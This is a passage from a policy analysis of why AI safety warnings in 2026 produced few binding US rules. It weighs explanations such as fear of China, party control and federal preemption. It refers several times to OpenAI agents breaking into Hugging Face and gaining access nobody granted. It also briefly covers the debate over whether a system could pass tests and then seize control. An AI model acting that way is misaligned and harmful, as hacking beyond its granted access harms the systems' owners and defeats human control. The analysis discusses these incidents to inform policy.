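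The visceral condition may matter less than it seems, since the ozone hole had no visible victims either and still led to a global treaty. Years of argument had not settled what such systems could do to computer networks, but after the break-in Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about it. They were careful not to make the same claim about human survival.

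### What the incidents caused, and what Coxon caused

The highest level any new federal measure reached was 3. The table grades the main American responses and gives the most likely cause of each.

| Response | Date | Level | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in Congress for urgent action | From 8 September | 1 | Coxon's resignation |
| Sanders and Casar's plan for a ban | September | 2 | Coxon's resignation |
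| Hawley and Blumenthal's demand for a vote | 15 September | 2 | The incidents |
| White House accord | 29 September | 3 | Both |
| Super Intelligence Force | October | 1 | Both, through the accord |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | None; uses existing law | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Deadlines under the accord | 3 December | 3 | Both, through the accord |
| SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills | Early December | 2; would be 5 | Both, and probably the election |

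The case for Coxon's influence rests mostly on timing. The Hugging Face break-in had been news for weeks, but the rush of statements from Congress began within a day or so of his post. Solender credits the warnings with reviving existing bills. But Congress is normally away for much of August, so some of these statements might have come in September anyway. Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post, and Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident the day after it, which makes it impossible to cleanly separate the effects of the three events.

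The wording of the responses is a better guide to what prompted them. Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and did not need Coxon to make their case. The accord's request that companies stop their models from hacking is plainly about the summer's incidents. Sanders's ban on superintelligence, by contrast, addresses the danger Coxon described, which is a more likely reason for such a ban than a break-in at a software platform.

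The Thune–Klobuchar bill is the clearest case of a government effort that neither event started. Two days after Coxon's post, Gold reported that senators were close to introducing a bill, and two days is too little time to negotiate one. The Thune–Klobuchar text also built on work from the previous Congress. The warnings gave the senators a reason to hurry, but three weeks later they still had no agreement.

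## Why have the warnings not produced more binding rules?

Members of Congress who declined to act on AI in September 2026 gave reasons that included China and a shortage of working days. Comparing Washington with California, New York, the European Union and China helps test these reasons, because an explanation for inaction in one place should also fit what happened elsewhere. Because the comparison covers only five governments, which differ in many ways, it can rule out explanations more easily than it can prove them.

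### Fear of losing to China

*Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) calls competition with China the main argument against regulation. According to this argument, rules that slow American developers let Chinese ones catch up, and the winner will gain enormous economic and military power. Senator Ted Cruz said he would rather "killer robots" be American than Chinese.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he is right, a six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead. A 30-day review before release, like the voluntary one Trump introduced that month, would use up a ninth to a sixth of it, or less if the developer kept training new models during the review. Publishing a safety framework would take almost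 no time. Fear of China is therefore a serious argument against a pause but a weak one against disclosure, yet Congress has required neither.

If China were the main obstacle, American leaders should also welcome Chinese offers to cooperate, but they have done so only in part. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen two months later, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Trump may doubt that Xi would keep a promise, which would be reasonable without inspections. But an objection to constraining AI at all would apply even if China had no AI industry.

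China has treated regulation and competition as compatible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In November the government described plans for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no text or starting date. For now, the government mostly enforces labelling of AI-generated content and rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). So China isn't yet restraining its developers in the way Amodei wants governments to restrain American ones.

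Chinese commentators have their own version of the marketing charge. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think both American camps, including the one that wants to slow down, are trying to contain China. If Chinese officials believe this, American warnings will do little to persuade them to accept limits.

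Other governments worry about their AI industries but mention China less. California's governor feared a chilling effect on local companies. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 to give companies more time to comply, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Fear of damaging a valuable industry fits more of the cases than fear of China does.

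### Party control and the president

Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January 2027, and Trump opposes new AI rules. Party control is not the whole explanation, though. Democratic legislators in California and New York voted to ban unreasonably risky AI releases, but Democratic governors stopped both bans.

Congress also passed no frontier safety law in 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office, when Democrats held the White House and the Senate but not the House. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a bipartisan AI law and did much of the Senate's work on it in private meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg, who objected to the meetings at the time, call them a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). Public hearings might not have produced a law either.

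Since 2025, Trump's opposition to binding rules has mattered more than his party's. Several Republicans want rules. One of them, Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Trump could still veto any bill that these Republicans passed with Democrats. Partly for this reason, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, thought federal consensus almost unimaginable until early 2029, whichever party won the midterms.

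The next Congress will test whether Trump is the only obstacle to binding rules on AI. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). The letter names AI safety as one of three priorities and suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, has promised compulsory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). If Trump vetoes such a bill, he will clearly be the obstacle, but if Democrats can't agree on one, that will show there were other obstacles too.

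Policymakers may also be less able than before to excuse inaction by saying that AI is a low priority for the public. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. But the polls asked about the two together, so some of those voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

### The dispute over federal preemption

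People who want AI rules disagree about federal preemption, which would replace state laws with one national law. Republicans who would accept new federal duties mostly want preemption, while many Democrats and safety groups won't give up state laws for a weak federal one. A bill therefore loses one group's support whether or not it includes preemption.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but says it should not pass as written. The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors. It would also have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the safety documents that companies publish. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing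 any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

No existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody can be sure which state laws a court would strike down. Trahan's office said those laws would include California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking AI content, Roll Call reported. Neither has much to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks an overwhelming majority of safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. If so, the dispute is partly about how the bill is worded.

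But the same bargain appeared again in the Senate draft that Stan described in September, which combined a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state laws. Trahan's revised bill in December left stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte had not formally joined it.

The dispute over preemption explains the deadlock in Congress in 2026 fairly well. It can't explain why Congress failed to pass binding rules in 2023 and 2024, when no state had a frontier safety law to override. California, New York and Illinois had no comparable dispute when they passed their laws. The EU avoided one by adopting a single law before its members had frontier safety laws to defend.

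### Committees and the calendar

AI touches so many subjects that several committees can claim it, and each can delay a bill that gives the work to another. The House and Senate bills that Roll Call described in September would have put three different departments in charge: Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce. Trahan preferred Commerce because the work would then be "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations over the Thune–Klobuchar bill, although her committee would probably have had to approve it. Hickenlooper and Gallego both want a select committee on AI, which would bring the subject under a single committee but could add to the number of committees a bill has to satisfy.

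Congress also had little time to pass an AI bill. Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing one would certainly be impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the weeks after them. Yet News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress could still plausibly pass a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI, which appear on voters' monthly bills.

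The calendar therefore explains why nothing passed in September, but not why nothing had passed in the previous three years. Slow procedure can still produce binding law, as it did in the EU, which took more than three years to adopt the AI Act.

### Divisions among people who want rules

People who warn about AI ask for very different things, from published safety reports to a ban on superintelligence. Under Sanders and Casar's plan, violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. A politician who hears all of these demands can support one bill and praise another without voting for any. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI backed talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in September, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry regulate itself.

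If this disagreement is the main obstacle, the laws that passed should contain only what nearly everyone accepts, and they mostly do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, international agreements and company proposals. All nine require a published safety framework, an assessment of each model's risks and steps to reduce them. Lawmakers dropped more demanding ideas. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it.

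Industry pressure would produce the same pattern, because companies find disclosure rules easiest to accept. The history of the bills is better explained by industry pressure than by disagreements among advocates. Advocates in California and New York agreed enough to get bans through both legislatures, so their disagreements can't be what stopped those bans. Disagreements are probably a bigger obstacle in Congress, where no bill has had a single group of supporters behind it.

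#### Extinction and present harms

Another division is between people who focus on extinction and people who focus on present harms. If this division has held back regulation, laws that address both groups' concerns should go further than laws that address only one group's. The EU's AI Act addresses both, and CSIS found that it covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. But California passed separate laws for each group's concerns, so either group can succeed without the other's cooperation.

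There is little sign that campaigners on present harms defeated a catastrophe bill in California or New York. Their split with campaigners on catastrophic risk matters more when a bill would preempt state laws. Opponents of the Great American AI Act include child-safety advocates, according to Bullock, and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Someone who values California's law on training data would lose it in exchange for protection against a disaster they may not believe in. They could reject that as a poor trade without being hostile to people who worry about extinction.

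Liability could appeal to both sides. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University, told Phillips that whatever people think about doomsday, AI makers should bear some responsibility for preventing fraud. The same principle could cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers.

### The case for holding back

Perhaps lawmakers are right to be cautious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Researchers must invent a method, companies must turn it into useful products, and then organizations must change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

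They also distinguish a system's capability from its power over the world, which depends on what people let it do. A business would test an AI on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and could limit its access, monitor it and cut it off. They consider it speculative that a system would behave well in all these tests and then seize control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction well enough to weigh it against the drawbacks of a law, because there is no record of similar events to calculate it from. They also argue that drastic remedies could make society less safe. If governments allowed only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI, those companies would become extremely powerful, and one failure could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call resilience, which means improving the defences of computer networks, public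 health and other institutions so that society can cope with whatever AI does.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting non-profit that Kokotajlo runs, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals take up AI much faster than institutions approve it. Its more important argument was that AI could speed up AI research inside a single company, even if hospitals and banks changed nothing. In that case, the slow spread of products would offer no protection.

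The events of 2026 weaken part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they gained access that nobody had chosen to give them. Resilience has also proved hard to achieve, since maintainers of open-source software have repaired few of the flaws that Anthropic reported. But a break-in is much less serious than extinction, and engineers can learn from it as they do from other accidents. The objection that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction is as strong as it was in 2025.

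Sceptics can also point to disappointing results from existing rules. Bullock complains that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework. He also expects auditors in Illinois to compete by being lenient, because the companies they audit will pay them. He concludes that the country needs stronger federal rules, but a sceptic could conclude that AI laws just produce paperwork.

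Even so, the case for restraint doesn't justify Congress's rejection of the disclosure law as well as the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency and better evidence. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting would be useful, and that governments should build up the capacity to follow the technology. A legislature that shared their reasons for restraint would reject a ban but pass a disclosure law. California did almost exactly that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, and then signed SB 53.

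Some Republicans say the subject is too hard. When asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, Ralph Norman of South Carolina replied, "It's too complex a subject." That is a fair reason not to rush detailed rules, but an equally good reason to fund the experts who could write them. Bullock argues that such expertise takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof may be unable to act on it.

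### How much the marketing charge matters

A few lawmakers use the charge that AI warnings are marketing as a reason not to act. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes two House Republicans. Troy Downing of Montana said that the executives could stop work in their own companies, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina was sceptical of big businesses that want to use "big government to suppress competition". Sacks has argued much the same, and Basu reports that other allies of Trump, including venture capitalists, see the warnings as a ploy to lock in favourable regulation.

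People's earlier conduct gives some evidence of whether they believe what they say, which a quotation alone can't show. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order in January 2025 and tried to discourage state laws that December, long before the warnings he called a hoax, so suspicion of those warnings can't have caused those earlier actions. He may believe the warnings are a hoax, but the claim is convenient for him and for the many investors who would make more money with fewer rules.

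Knott's position is easier to test. If he is worried about small companies, he should have little objection to a law like SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers. If he opposes it too, fear of regulatory capture is probably not his main reason. Downing's argument has the same weakness as Johnson's, which is that a company in a race has little reason to stop unless its competitors do too.

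Distrust of AI companies doesn't have to lead to inaction. Hawley opposed giving them an antitrust exemption and also sponsored a bill to test their models. Cantwell wants independent testing because she objects to letting the industry do what it likes. Newsom vetoed the most ambitious American bill of the period but accepted that the danger was worth acting on.

The charge that the warnings are marketing therefore seems to have given people who already opposed regulation a better argument, but there is little evidence that it created many new opponents. Its effect could be larger than it appears from the public record, because an undecided legislator who assumes the warnings are advertising may never read a bill or ask for a briefing, and would have no reason to say so publicly.

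### What the comparison favours

| Explanation | What it fits | What it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of China | Washington's refusal to consider a pause | The lack of even a federal disclosure law |
| Party control | Disclosure laws in three states run by Democrats | Democratic governors stopping stronger rules; no federal law in 2023–24 |
| Presidential opposition | Washington since 2025 | Washington before 2025 |
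| Federal preemption | The deadlock in Congress in 2026 | Congress in 2023–24; the governors' decisions |
| Committees and the calendar | September 2026 | The three years before it |
| Advocates asking for different things | Many rival bills in Congress | Two state legislatures agreeing on a ban |
| Extinction versus present harms | Opposition to the Great American AI Act | California passing laws on both |
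| Justified caution | California's move from a veto to a disclosure law | Congress passing no disclosure law |
| The marketing charge | Statements by a few Republicans and Trump's allies | Newsom's veto; distrustful lawmakers who want strict rules |

Fear of damaging a valuable industry best explains why American and European rules have mostly stopped at disclosure and modest duties to manage risk. This fear is present in Sacramento, Brussels and Washington, and among politicians of both American parties, and the companies' lobbying and campaign spending strengthen it. Trump's opposition and the dispute over preemption best explain why the federal government has not even required disclosure. China is a poor comparison in both cases, because its government has no opposition party to negotiate with and regulates AI largely to protect its own control.

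Some of these explanations have so far predicted the same votes. A senator who fears China and a senator who fears losing donations from AI investors would both oppose a pause. If China's planned safety standards take effect and the first senator's position doesn't soften, fear of China was probably not the real reason. It is just as hard to tell whether a governor who accepts disclosure rules but rejects a ban sincerely doubts the evidence or is responding to industry pressure. The incident reports that companies now have to file in California could help, because alarming reports should change the mind of a governor who was waiting for evidence, but not of one who was mainly protecting the industry.
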